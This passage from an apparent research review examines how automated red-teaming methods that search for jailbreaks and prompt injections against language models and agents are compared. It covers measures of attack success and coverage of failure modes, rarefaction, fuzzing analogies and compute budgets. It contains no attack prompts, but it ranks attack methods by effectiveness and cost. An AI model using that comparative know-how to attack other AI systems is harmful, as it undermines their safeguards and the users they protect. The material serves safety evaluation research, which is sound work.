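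Jailbreak-Zero allows a finer look at the price of variety, because Hu and colleagues changed one setting at a time. Their method gives the generator a description of a prohibited category of content and asks for thousands of test inputs. An input counts as a success only if all five responses sampled from the target break the policy. They report four measures:

- Policy coverage is the share of 14 policies on which more than 10% of inputs are successful and sufficiently different from each other.
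- The error rate is the share of inputs that succeed, averaged over the policies.
- Diversity is the average number of topic clusters among up to 1,000 successes per policy.
- Fidelity compares the inputs with real users' messages, and a higher value means a closer resemblance.

Hu and colleagues tested an untrained generator and several trained ones against Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They used pairs of successful and unsuccessful inputs for the training. For some versions they first removed near-duplicates from the successful inputs, and for one of these they also added pairs that favoured realistic wording.

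| Generator | Policy coverage | Error rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to change topic | 57% | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained on successes | 93% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on varied successes | 86% | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on varied, realistic successes | 86% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Telling the untrained generator to change topic raised diversity by 15% and cut the error rate by almost a quarter. Among the trained generators, removing near-duplicates raised diversity by 90% and cut the error rate by only 7%. A developer with the same priorities in both cases might reasonably reject the first trade-off and accept the second, which added much more diversity for a smaller drop in the error rate.

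The last generator in the table beats both untrained ones on all four measures, so training moved the frontier outward. Trade-offs remain among the three trained generators. The first has the highest error rate, the second has the highest diversity and the third has the highest fidelity, so none dominates another.

### Do success and variety rise together?

In ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.864 between the error rate and the number of failure clusters. This seems to support the objection that these conflicts are exceptions, and that a method that finds more failures will usually find more kinds of failure too. If so, either measure could stand in for the other.

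That correlation is across targets, however, so it means that models which fail more often also tend to fail in more ways, as one would expect of weaker models. It doesn't follow that, for a given model, the method with the higher error rate finds more failure modes. Suppose that on a weak model, method A finds 60 failures in four modes and method B finds 40 in ten, while on a strong model, A finds 20 in one mode and B finds 10 in four. Both methods find more failures and more modes on the weak model, but on each model A finds more failures than B in fewer modes.

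Across the five AgentDojo runs in the AutoPI table, the rank correlation between scenarios broken and techniques covered is −0.8. However, five runs are very few, two of them overlap, and adding the benchmark's fixed injection on its own, which ranks last on both measures, would bring the correlation to about zero. These results are not enough to show that success and variety usually conflict, but they don't support using one as a measure of the other.

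Results against a harder target, Claude Haiku 5.5, were more favourable to the reply. Full broke 6 of 97 scenarios, which no other method exceeded, and covered nine techniques, more than any other. It therefore dominated all of its rivals, including Seed-Exploit, which also broke six scenarios but covered only five techniques. When a target resists nearly everything, a search that tries many techniques may be the only one with much chance of succeeding. But each method had only four to six successes, so one more for a rival could have ended Full's dominance.

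In software testing, a fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of generated inputs to other software to expose bugs. Because bugs are rare, researchers often rank fuzzers by code coverage (how much of the tested software's code the inputs cause to run) rather than by the number of bugs found. They reason that a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested this practice by running ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination. Code coverage and the number of bugs found rose together during a run, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. But at the end of the runs, the ranking of fuzzers by coverage had a correlation of only 0.50 with the ranking by bugs found. The first correlation is high largely because both numbers rise with time for every fuzzer,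 just as a weaker target raises both numbers for every search method.

The disagreement was smaller when two fuzzers differed significantly on both code coverage and bug finding. In those cases, the fuzzer that did better on one measure did worse on the other for about 11% of programs. This fell to about 4% at the strictest significance threshold, but only 11 of the 45 pairs met that threshold on enough programs.

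Later work suggests that much of the remaining disagreement was noise. *In Bugs We Trust* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, 2026) reanalysed nine of the fuzzers on 16 test programs. The study repeatedly split the programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and compared the rankings. It did the same with eight fuzzers on 18 of the 21 test programs in Magma, a collection built around known bugs.

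| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Correlation, 2022 data | Correlation, Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| bugs | bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| code coverage | code coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| code coverage | bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

In the 2022 data, code coverage predicted a separate ranking by bugs better than bugs themselves did. Two noisy rankings can't agree closely even if they measure the same quality. A standard correction divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For Magma this gives

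$$\frac{0.61}{\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.60}} \approx 0.89$$

For the 2022 data, the result is slightly above 1, which can happen because all three correlations are estimates. Without the noise, code coverage and bug finding might rank these fuzzers in almost the same order.

This is good evidence that two measures can agree more closely than a single comparison suggests, but weak evidence that success and variety agree, because the bug count already measures variety. Böhme and colleagues removed duplicates from 341,595 bug reports to get 235 distinct bugs, so their count is much like a count of failure modes, and code coverage is a proxy for it. The counterpart of an error rate would be the share of inputs that crash the program, which a fuzzer could raise by triggering one bug repeatedly.

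Fuzzing research also gives a reason to distrust comparisons on a single target. When Madadi and colleagues ranked fuzzers by bugs found on one program and then on another, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.07 in the 2022 data and 0.18 on Magma. Nobody has measured this correlation for methods that search for weaknesses in AI models, but AutoPI's two strategies conflicted against Qwen3.6-35B and did not conflict against Claude Haiku 5.5. An evaluator needs to run both methods on several targets to learn whether they trade success for variety in general, and at what rate.

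## How can coverage of failure modes be measured without favouring one method?

Counting failure modes requires a rule for deciding when two failures are of the same kind. In the example of methods A and B, sorting A's 60 failures into two modes and B's 30 into eight assumed such a rule. In practice, an evaluator has to choose the rule, and that choice can determine which method appears to find more varied failures. Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, called for consistent measures of diversity because methods differ in which attacks they treat as worth finding. Two years later, Damianakis and Psounis wrote that the field still had no shared standard for what makes one technique different from another.

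### Categories fixed in advance

An evaluator can list categories before the search starts and count those in which a method finds at least one failure. PIAtlas, the taxonomy of injection techniques that AutoPI works from, is one such list. A grid like the one in Rainbow Teaming can also be used, with each cell as a category. The evaluator uses the same list for every method, so the counts are easy to compare.

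This approach assumes that the list contains the differences that matter. A method gets no credit for a kind of failure that the list omits. The list's level of detail matters too, as the results on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B show. "Full" is AutoPI's coverage strategy.

| Method | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | 31 | 78 |
| PIMiner | 6 | 22 | 48 |
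| Climbing the Hill | 6 | 21 | 38 |

The three methods tie on classes, but Full is well ahead on the finer levels, so the comparison depends on which level is used. Grids have the same problem because someone has to choose the cell size, as Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score*.

Inputs that belong to several categories can inflate this kind of count, because one success counts for each of those categories. A single lucky success in each category can also inflate it, but the 10% threshold in Jailbreak-Zero's policy coverage guards against that.

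### Clusters found afterwards

ProbeLLM instead groups failures after the search, which can reveal modes that nobody thought to list. This assumes that failures with similar embeddings have the same cause. Clustering may also separate failures that share a cause. For example, rounding too early can cause wrong answers to questions about angles and percentages, but the algorithm may put these failures in separate groups because the topics differ. A method can therefore raise its cluster count by triggering the same error in many topics. The count also depends on the algorithm's settings, such as the minimum group size.

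A larger set of failures usually produces more clusters, so a method that submits 500 failures has an advantage over one that submits 50, even if both draw on the same modes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) makes the related point that counting the distinct meanings in a small sample of a model's answers underestimates how many the model can produce.

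Pooling the failures and clustering them once is fairer than clustering each method's failures separately, which may produce broad groups for one method and narrow groups for the other. The evaluator should hide which method found each failure during clustering, then count the clusters that each method reached. The pool should contain the same number of failures from each method, or the larger contributor will largely determine where the clusters form.

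### Distances between embeddings

The third approach uses no categories. The evaluator turns each failure into an embedding and measures how spread out the embeddings are. The simplest measure is the mean distance between all pairs of embeddings.

Friedman and Dieng proposed the Vendi score as an alternative. It starts from a table $K$ that holds the similarity of every pair among $n$ failures, with 1 for identical items. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

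$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

with $0 \ln 0$ taken as 0. The eigenvalues add up to 1 and act like the shares of separate groups. The result is an effective number of distinct items, which is 1 if all the failures are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common.

Suppose two failures have a similarity of 1 if they share a mode and 0 if they don't. Method A finds 30 failures in each of two modes, so its Vendi score is 2. Method B finds failures in eight modes, with 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in each, and scores 7.2. Its score is below 8 because the failures are spread unevenly across the modes.

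Mean distance is 0.51 for A and 0.88 for B, which greatly understates the difference between them. It increases little once there are already several modes. In a large sample, going from 10 equally common modes to 20 raises mean distance only from about 0.90 to 0.95 but doubles the Vendi score.

Mean distance can even rank two methods in the wrong order. For example, one method's failures might form two tight groups at a distance of 1 from each other, while another's form ten tight groups, each at a distance of 0.5 from the rest. The mean distance is about 0.50 for the first method and 0.45 for the second, but their Vendi scores, taking similarity as 1 minus distance, are 2.0 and 5.3.

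*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 diversity measures on series of datasets with 10,000 items each. The datasets in a series differed only in the number of categories, the evenness of their sizes or the separation between them, and the test was whether each measure put them in the right order. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation with the right order was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy. The correlation for mean distance was only about half what it had been on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

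No measure responded to only one of the three changes. A higher Vendi score may therefore mean that there are more modes, that failures are spread more evenly across them, or that the modes are further apart. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give rare items. Method B scores 8 on the version that ignores how common each mode is and 5 on the version that depends only on the most common one. The first version is better suited to a search for rare failures, but with real embeddings it tends to count every slightly different text as a new item.

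Results also change with the encoder, the model that produces the embeddings. Su and colleagues found that mean distance tracked the number of categories poorly with one encoder and reasonably well with another. Cosmetic edits can raise both mean distance and the Vendi score. Damianakis and Psounis cite earlier work in which generators inflated embedding diversity by changing capitalisation and adding irrelevant text. Such edits don't increase coverage measured with a taxonomy, because the technique stays the same.

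### When the search and the score share a taxonomy

A method that works through a list of categories tends to do well when the evaluator measures coverage with the same list. For example, in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) required their search to cover at least 80% of six threat categories, then scored it on how many of the six it covered. The search found 47 vulnerabilities across all six categories. Without the coverage requirement, it found 44, but in only two categories.

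The full score therefore mainly shows that the search met its own requirement. It also doesn't distinguish the method from every rival, since one that found only 23 vulnerabilities still had at least one in each category.

The same circularity can arise without a taxonomy, when a method is scored on the distance it optimises. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly selects responses for quality and for a large mean distance between their embeddings. On one benchmark, its unsafe responses had a mean cosine distance of 0.47, compared with 0.31 for ordinary sampling. The method also led on measures of repeated wording, and those results are better evidence of variety because it doesn't directly optimise those measures.

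Coverage in a method's own taxonomy still has some value. AutoPI gets credit for a technique only when an injection succeeds, and asking the generator for that technique doesn't guarantee success. But the count is unfair to a rival that varies its inputs in ways the taxonomy doesn't record. This objection applies particularly to AutoPI, because Damianakis and Psounis created both the search method and PIAtlas. As precautions, they labelled every method's successes from the text alone, added a measure that uses no taxonomy, and compared methods at equal sample size.

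Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the techniques in each successful injection in three separate calls. Each call included the taxonomy's definitions and the injection's text, but not the method that wrote it. A technique counted if Claude reported it in at least two of the three calls. On average, 90% of the techniques reported for a text in either of two calls were reported in both.

Labelling from the text mattered a good deal. Only 78% of the successes from AutoPI's sweep through the taxonomy showed the technique that AutoPI had asked the generator to use. Damianakis and Psounis would have mislabelled the other 22% if they had credited the intended technique.

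Agreement between three calls to one model is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent experts, because the calls can share a mistake. To check accuracy, one of the researchers settled the labels on which pilot calls differed in 64 texts. Compared with the resulting labels, 89% of the sub-techniques that a single call reported were correct, and it found 87% of those present. This check would miss errors that all the pilot calls made.

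A safety filter also blocked 5% of the labelling calls, which excluded 123 successes. Of these, 62 came from PIMiner and 41 from Climbing the Hill, so the results for the methods compared with AutoPI may be missing one or two rare techniques.

To measure coverage without a taxonomy, Damianakis and Psounis replaced each injection's goal with a placeholder, so that two texts would differ only in how they pursued that goal. They then computed the mean distance between texts and the Vendi score. With their main encoder and 98 successes per method, Full and PIMiner both had a Vendi score of 9.7, and Climbing the Hill had 5.9. With a second encoder, PIMiner scored highest at 13.9, and three methods, including Full, scored between 10.6 and 11.8. The second encoder is the more independent check, because the main one also comes from the work on PIAtlas.

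The tie arises partly because AutoPI starts every scenario with the benchmark's fixed injection. That injection succeeds in 98 scenarios, so about a quarter of Full's successes are copies of one text. When Damianakis and Psounis excluded those scenarios for every method, Full led on both measures with both encoders. Its Vendi score with the main encoder was 14.9, compared with 10.1 for PIMiner. The injections AutoPI writes itself therefore seem more varied than PIMiner's, but its full set of successes is not clearly more varied.

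### Coverage at equal sample size

The third precaution deals with the advantage a method has when it finds more failures. Ecologists have long faced the same problem when comparing the number of species in samples of different sizes. They use rarefaction, which estimates how many species the larger sample would contain if it were cut down at random to the size of the smaller one.

Suppose a method found $N$ failures, of which $N_k$ belong to mode $k$, and the evaluator keeps $n$ of them at random. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible selections. A selection misses mode $k$ if all $n$ failures come from the other $N - N_k$, which can happen in $\binom{N-N_k}{n}$ ways. The probability that the selection includes mode $k$ is 1 minus the ratio of these numbers. Adding the probabilities over all the modes gives the expected number of modes, or equal-sample coverage:

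$$\text{Cov}(n) = \sum_{k} \left[ 1 - \frac{\binom{N-N_k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \right]$$

Say that one method found ten failures in four modes, split 7, 1, 1 and 1, and another found four failures in three modes, split 2, 1 and 1. The first has the higher raw count. To compare them at four failures, take the first method's large mode. Only three of its failures lie outside that mode, so any selection of four must include it. Each of the small modes has a probability of

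$$1 - \frac{\binom{9}{4}}{\binom{10}{4}} = 1 - \frac{126}{210} = 0.4$$

The first method's coverage at four failures is therefore 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, and the second method leads with 3.

Equal-sample coverage measures variety per failure. It gives no credit for finding more failures, so it should appear alongside the success rate.

On AgentDojo, Full covered 22.9 techniques at 98 successes, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. On the smaller benchmark, IPI Arena, no method had more than 13 labelled successes. At eight successes there, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and Full 8.8.

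Most of that reversal comes from the size of the sample. The table follows the two leading methods on AgentDojo.

| Successes in the sample | Full | PIMiner |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.1 | 14.3 |
| 98 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| about 400 | 31 | at most 22 |

The curves cross at around 60 successes. PIMiner starts ahead because its injections combine many techniques. The formula still works when a failure has several labels, but at $n = 1$ it equals the average number of labels per failure, which on IPI Arena was 5.2 for PIMiner and 1.6 for Full. As the sample grows, PIMiner repeats its usual combinations, while Full keeps adding techniques it rarely uses.

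Measures that don't reward multiple labels show no such deficit for Full on IPI Arena. Pairs of its successes shared fewer techniques than pairs of PIMiner's and were slightly further apart in embedding space. With eight successes per method, neither difference is strong evidence.

The comparison used a sample size of 98 because the least successful entry, the benchmark's fixed injection, broke 98 scenarios. Adding a weaker method with 30 successes would have reduced the sample size to 30, where PIMiner leads. A report should therefore show the whole curve, so that readers can see whether the order depends on the sample size.

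Comparing methods at equal sample size also understates the differences between them. If one method draws on 10 equally common modes and another on 20, ten random failures from each method's large set will contain about 6.5 and 8.0 modes, a ratio of 1.2 instead of 2. An alternative from ecology is to compare samples at equal completeness, meaning that the modes found so far account for the same share of all the failures each method would produce. The second method then needs about 21 failures to match the first method's ten, and the counts become 6.5 and 13, which preserves the ratio of 2. *On species richness and rarefaction* describes this proportionality as unique to the completeness-based approach. However, an evaluator has to estimate completeness, whereas sample size is known exactly.

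### What counts as a covered cell

Even with a fixed grid and equal budgets, which method covers the most cells can depend on what counts as covering a cell. Munshi and colleagues compared five methods on a 25 by 25 grid based on two features of an input's wording. They scored the severity of each response from 0 to 1, using the highest score the judges gave it in any of ten categories of harm. They counted the cells each method filled with any input, and also the cells whose input drew a response scoring above 0.5, here called a serious failure.

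These are the results for the open model GPT-OSS-20B. TAP is a relative of PAIR that searches a branching tree of inputs.

| Method | Cells filled | Cells with a serious failure | Serious share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 395 (63.20%) | 73 | 18% |
| MAP-Elites | 227 (36.32%) | 146 | 64% |
| GCG | 217 (34.72%) | 0 | 0% |
| TAP | 160 (25.60%) | 68 | 43% |
| Random | 5 (0.80%) | 3 | 60% |

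PAIR covers the most cells if every filled cell counts, but MAP-Elites leads by two to one if a cell must contain a serious failure. GCG filled almost as many cells as MAP-Elites but produced no serious failures. Counting every filled cell measures how widely a method varied its inputs, while counting only cells with a serious failure measures coverage of failures.

On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled 72% of the grid, more than on either of the other main targets, yet no method found a serious failure. Judging vulnerability by fill rate would therefore make the most robust of the three models look the most vulnerable.

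Munshi and colleagues also emphasise the share of filled cells that contain serious failures, a measure that favours MAP-Elites over PAIR. This is a poor way to score a search, because a method can raise its share by exploring less. Random search, for example, reached 60% with only five cells filled.

The count of serious failures also depends on the cut-off used. Severity on GPT-5-Mini never rose above 0.50, but it averaged 0.47 over the cells that MAP-Elites filled. With a cut-off of 0.45, at least two-fifths of those cells would have counted as serious instead of none. A report can show the count at several cut-offs so that its conclusions don't depend on one.

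MAP-Elites may also have had an advantage because half of its changes to an input aimed to move it along one of the two features that define the grid, and GPT-5-Mini both rewrote the inputs and scored their positions on the grid. PAIR filled far more cells than MAP-Elites on GPT-OSS-20B without this help, so searching along the grid's axes doesn't guarantee a high fill rate.

The two-to-one lead of MAP-Elites may not be stable. The main results give no variation between runs, and when Munshi and colleagues ran MAP-Elites three times on another model, Mistral Large 3, with a smaller budget, the number of serious cells averaged 146 with a standard deviation of 77. Their results for GCG on Llama-3-8B are also inconsistent, because they list 173 serious cells but give a fill rate that amounts to only 45 cells. The contrast between the two definitions is still large enough to illustrate the problem.

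### Estimating the modes not yet found

All the measures so far describe failures that a method has found. Ecologists also estimate how many species a sample has missed, mainly from those it contains only once or twice. If $f_1$ modes appear exactly once among $N$ failures, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure belongs to a new mode is $f_1/N$. With $f_2$ modes that appear exactly twice, the Chao1 estimate of the number of missing modes is

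$$\frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

This is a lower bound, so any estimate of completeness based on it is an upper bound, as *The Rest is Silence* (2025) explains in an application to music.

Method B has one mode with a single failure and one with two. Its next failure has an estimated 3% chance of revealing a new mode, and the estimated minimum number of missing modes is 0.5. Method A has 30 failures in each of its modes. Because none of its modes appears only once, its estimated chance of finding a new mode is zero. Yet B's results show that the same target has at least eight modes. The estimate for A may be right about what A would find if it continued, but it doesn't account for modes that A's search never reaches.

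Software testers use the same idea. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the chance that the next input reveals something new as a measure of the risk that remains after testing. Estimators of this chance assume that every input is drawn at random from the same distribution, which isn't true when a search learns from its results. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for species, warns that such feedback biases the estimates and can produce sudden surges of discoveries.

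PAIR and ProbeLLM both learn in this way. While ProbeLLM makes small changes to a question that has already caused a failure, most failures it finds will repeat modes already found, and few modes will appear only once. The estimated chance of finding a new mode will then be low, even if the next change of topic would reveal several. An evaluator can reduce this problem by freezing the generator after the search and drawing a fresh random sample of inputs from it, but the estimate will then apply only to the frozen generator.

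*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) used a related estimator to judge how much of a language model's knowledge had not appeared in its outputs, assuming that each item appears at its own constant average rate. That assumption fits repeated sampling from an unchanged model much better than it fits an adaptive search.

The estimators also need a reliable rule for telling modes apart. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing estimation to gaps in the data behind machine-learning systems, calls the definition of a "species" a key step. Small labelling errors can change the estimates greatly. If a judge wrongly put two of the six failures in B's largest mode into separate new modes, $f_1$ would rise from 1 to 3 and the estimated minimum from 0.5 to 4.5.

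Predicting far beyond the existing sample is riskier. The Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many new modes would appear if the method found $t$ times as many additional failures:

$$t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \cdots$$

For another 30 failures from method B ($t = 1$), the estimator predicts no new modes. For another 60 ($t = 2$), it predicts minus 26, which is impossible. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the estimator performs well until the sample has doubled and can become unstable beyond that. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* similarly advises against extrapolating the number of species beyond two or three times the smallest sample.

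The overlap between methods provides another estimate of the total number of modes. If two independent searches find $a$ and $b$ modes with $m$ in common, the total is roughly $ab/m$. On AgentDojo, Full covered 31 techniques and three rival methods together covered 28, with 25 in common, which gives 31 × 28 / 25 ≈ 35. The PIAtlas taxonomy has 34 techniques, and the methods together found all of them. But if searches find the same easy modes and miss the same hard ones, $m$ will be too large and the estimate too low. This check also couldn't reveal a technique missing from PIAtlas, because the labels came from that list.

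## Which budget should be matched?

Attack success rate (ASR) and coverage both tend to rise as a method uses more resources, so a comparison is not very informative unless the methods had similar resources. But equalising one resource usually leaves others unequal. Two methods that make the same number of attempts can differ more than twentyfold in the compute they use, and if their compute is matched instead, one may test the target twenty times as often as the other. Which of these inequalities matters depends on which resource is scarce for the person using the results.

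| Matched budget | Suits someone who | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | wants to know how a target holds up against an attacker with a limited number of tries | the work behind each try |
| Target calls | has rate-limited access to the target, or expects repeated calls to draw attention | the work of the generator and judge |
| Generated tokens (words or pieces of words) | runs methods on similar models | the text the models read, and model size |
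| GPU time | runs everything on their own processors | fees for hosted models |
| Money | pays for everything, as a developer testing a product does | delay and access limits |
| Elapsed time | has to finish before a release date | the number of machines at work |
| Human effort | has few skilled testers | computing |

### Equal steps, unequal effort

Even a query count can mean different things in different papers. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) allowed three attack methods up to ten queries per goal. One of them, GCG, tries 128 candidate inputs on the target at every step and picks one, but the study counted the whole step as a single query. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for running such attacks, defines a query as one pass of an input through the model. By that definition, ten steps of GCG take at least 1,280 queries.

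The amount of computing per step varies just as much. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many arithmetic operations several methods need when they attack Llama 3.1 8B. A step of GCG takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, a step of PAIR 9.7 × 10¹³, and sampling one more response of 256 tokens only 3.8 × 10¹². With equal steps, GCG therefore uses 3.4 times as much computing as PAIR, and an evaluator could use the computing for one GCG step to sample 87 more responses to an input already found. For this reason, *AdversariaLLM* records the computing used to find an input separately from the computing used to sample responses to it.

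The choice of budget unit can reverse a ranking. Ehghaghi's team compared PAIR with JailBroken, which picks at random from eight ready-made templates, on the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu3-DPO. After ten steps, PAIR succeeded on 75% of goals and JailBroken on 67%. But PAIR needed about 80 trillion operations per goal to reach a 50% success rate, while JailBroken needed about 41 trillion. PAIR is therefore the better choice for someone limited to ten steps, and JailBroken for someone who pays for computing and needs to succeed on only half the goals.

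Ehghaghi and colleagues also count the judge's usage toward every method's budget. That seems right for PAIR, which uses each verdict to revise its input. It is harder to justify for JailBroken, which uses the verdict only to determine when to stop, not to choose its next template. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting the judge's usage separately.

Matching methods by tokens accounts for differences in query length, which matching by number of queries ignores. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of getting language models to reason better. One is to sample many independent answers and take the most common. Another is a debate, in which several copies of the model read each other's answers and revise their own. With about 20 queries for each method, taking the most common answer usually matched or beat the debate. Its advantage was larger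 when the researchers counted tokens, because in later rounds of a debate every copy reads what the others wrote. A generator that rereads its own failed attempts uses extra tokens in the same way.

Money adds prices to the token count. Wang and colleagues write the cost of using a hosted model as

$$\text{cost} = \alpha_1 n_I + \alpha_2 n_O$$

where $n_I$ and $n_O$ are the numbers of input and output tokens and the two $\alpha$s are their prices. For a weakness search, the price of the target often matters most. Suppose that one method's generator costs $0.001 per attempt and another's $0.024. If running the target costs $0.001, the totals are $0.002 and $0.025, a ratio of more than 12. If running the target costs $0.10, they are $0.101 and $0.124, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. With an expensive target, matching money is therefore nearly the same as matching target calls.

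Human effort is the hardest to put on the same scale. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition in which people attacked some of the same defences as an automated search. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful input on each challenge, so competitors had a reason to keep submitting after they succeeded. The number of submissions therefore overstates how many they needed to succeed, and it doesn't include the time they spent thinking between submissions. Hours of skilled work would be a better unit, but the organisers of an online contest can't easily observe them.

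### Partial matches

Many comparisons match the number of iterations, which is easy to set but may equalise very little. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, 2026) gave each of three methods 500 iterations per goal on 18 goals, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. The results for two of the methods follow.

| | GPTFuzzer | PAPILLON |
|---|---|---|
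| Target queries | 9,000 | 6,600 |
| Tokens used by the hosted generator and judge | 988,160 | 3,788,181 |
| Fees | $0.47 | $2.70 |
| Elapsed time | 3 h 08 min | 5 h 47 min |
| Goals reached | 15 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

GPTFuzzer writes one template per iteration and tries it on all 18 goals, so 500 templates produced 9,000 queries. PAPILLON writes a new input for each goal. GPTFuzzer used less money and time than PAPILLON, so a bigger budget of either can't explain its lead, but it did send the target 36% more queries.

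PAPILLON used fewer queries because it leaves a goal once its own judge declares success. At 500 queries each, the 14 goals it missed would have taken 7,000 queries, more than it made in total, so it must have stopped early on some of them. Perhaps its judge had declared successes that the final judge rejected, or perhaps its generator refused to work on certain goals, which Martignago and colleagues say sometimes happened. Either way, PAPILLON didn't get the full benefit of its nominally equal budget.

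Zhao and colleagues matched the number of gradient steps, the updates that train a generator. They also kept the other training settings the same, so this is a closer match than running different algorithms for the same number of iterations. The amount of compute may still differ, because DiveR-CT and the methods it was compared with use different calculations for their rewards.

Zhao's team also matched an outcome, the share of inputs that succeeded. They adjusted an earlier method, CRT, until its share was close to DiveR-CT's, and then compared variety. In one pair the shares were 69.2% for CRT and 68.6% for DiveR-CT, and DiveR-CT scored higher on all four measures of variety. This works well when two objectives conflict, because neither method can gain variety by succeeding less often. The match was looser at the lowest success level, where CRT reached 44.4% and DiveR-CT 48.5%, but DiveR-CT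 was ahead there on both success and variety.

### What an attempt costs in AutoPI

The comparison of AutoPI with its rivals has the most careful compute accounting in this literature. Damianakis and Psounis count the tokens that all the models generate during an attempt, including the target's, and convert them at 800 tokens per GPU-second. An attempt uses about 0.6 GPU-seconds with AutoPI, 1.8 with Climbing the Hill, 2.9 with AutoDojo and 14.4 with PIMiner. (AutoDojo uses a language model to improve its injections step by step and needs no training.) With 60 GPU-seconds, an evaluator can therefore run about 100 attempts with AutoPI, 33 with Climbing the Hill, 20 with AutoDojo or 4 with PIMiner.

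Every method must run the target once per attempt, so the differences between methods come mainly from the generator. AutoPI's generator writes one short line. PIMiner's reads a long library of strategies and the record of its last attempt, then writes about ten thousand tokens.

The conversion rate is rough, because busy servers produced between 600 and 1,035 tokens per second. Even if AutoPI ran at the slowest rate and Climbing the Hill at the fastest, AutoPI would still use less compute per attempt. The accounts also leave out input tokens, which is a more serious gap. PIMiner's generator processes many of these, so its true compute use is probably higher than 14.4.

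Capping attempts doesn't fix how much compute a method uses, because each method stops working on a scenario at a different point. Damianakis and Psounis therefore matched compute across whole runs. AutoPI's coverage strategy, Full, generated 147 million tokens on all of AgentDojo, which takes about 51 GPU-hours at 800 tokens per second. They gave the other methods the same budget and calculated how many attempts per scenario it would allow.

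| Method | Attempts per scenario | Share of the allowance used | ASR, full benchmark | ASR without the hardest suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 1.0 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| AutoPI, Seed-Exploit | 601 | 0.75 | 68.2% | 86.9% |
| PIMiner | 32 | 1.0 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| AutoPI, Full | 529 | 1.0 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| AutoDojo | 99 per entry point, plus 5 replays | about 3 | not run | 62.2% |

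AutoDojo exceeded its budget by a factor of three, and it doesn't log individual attempts, so its score at the budget limit is unknown. Its final score of 62.2% is therefore an upper bound on what it would have reached within its budget. Both AutoPI strategies beat that bound, so they lead despite the overrun. However, the overrun prevents a comparison with AutoPI's sweep alone, which reached 50.8% with less than a third of the budget.

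Seed-Exploit's lead over PIMiner also holds when PIMiner gets more compute. In a longer run of 100 attempts per scenario, PIMiner used about 159 GPU-hours, three times the allowance, and still broke only 65.4% of scenarios. On the first attempt, however, PIMiner broke 31.9% and AutoPI 10.4%. A tester who can try each scenario only once should choose PIMiner over AutoPI, and one with plenty of access but a fixed compute budget should choose Seed-Exploit. Climbing the Hill beats both choices in either situation, with 42.6% on the first attempt, provided that someone else has already trained it.

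These compute figures don't carry over to other benchmarks. On IPI Arena, an attempt took 1.8 GPU-seconds for AutoPI, 1.6 for Climbing the Hill and 10.6 for PIMiner, so AutoPI no longer used less compute than Climbing the Hill. The ratios are different again for elapsed time. Two GPUs ran about 100 AutoPI attempts per minute against Claude Haiku 5.5 but only 2 PIMiner attempts, partly because PIMiner has to finish one attempt at a scenario before it starts the next.

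For Haiku 5.5, a hosted model that charges for use, Damianakis and Psounis set no equal-cost budgets, because their accounts leave out the fees. Full no longer dominates against that target if target calls count as a measure, since it broke six scenarios with about 44,500 runs of the agent, while Climbing the Hill broke five with 9,700. AutoPI's sweep alone also broke five, with 11,400 runs. At that budget the sweep covered six techniques and Climbing the Hill seven, so the two approaches are about level when they make similar numbers of calls.

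### Who pays for training

Some methods spend a lot before their first attempt. If training costs $T$ and each attempt costs $c$, then $n$ attempts cost

$$\text{total cost} = T + c \cdot n$$

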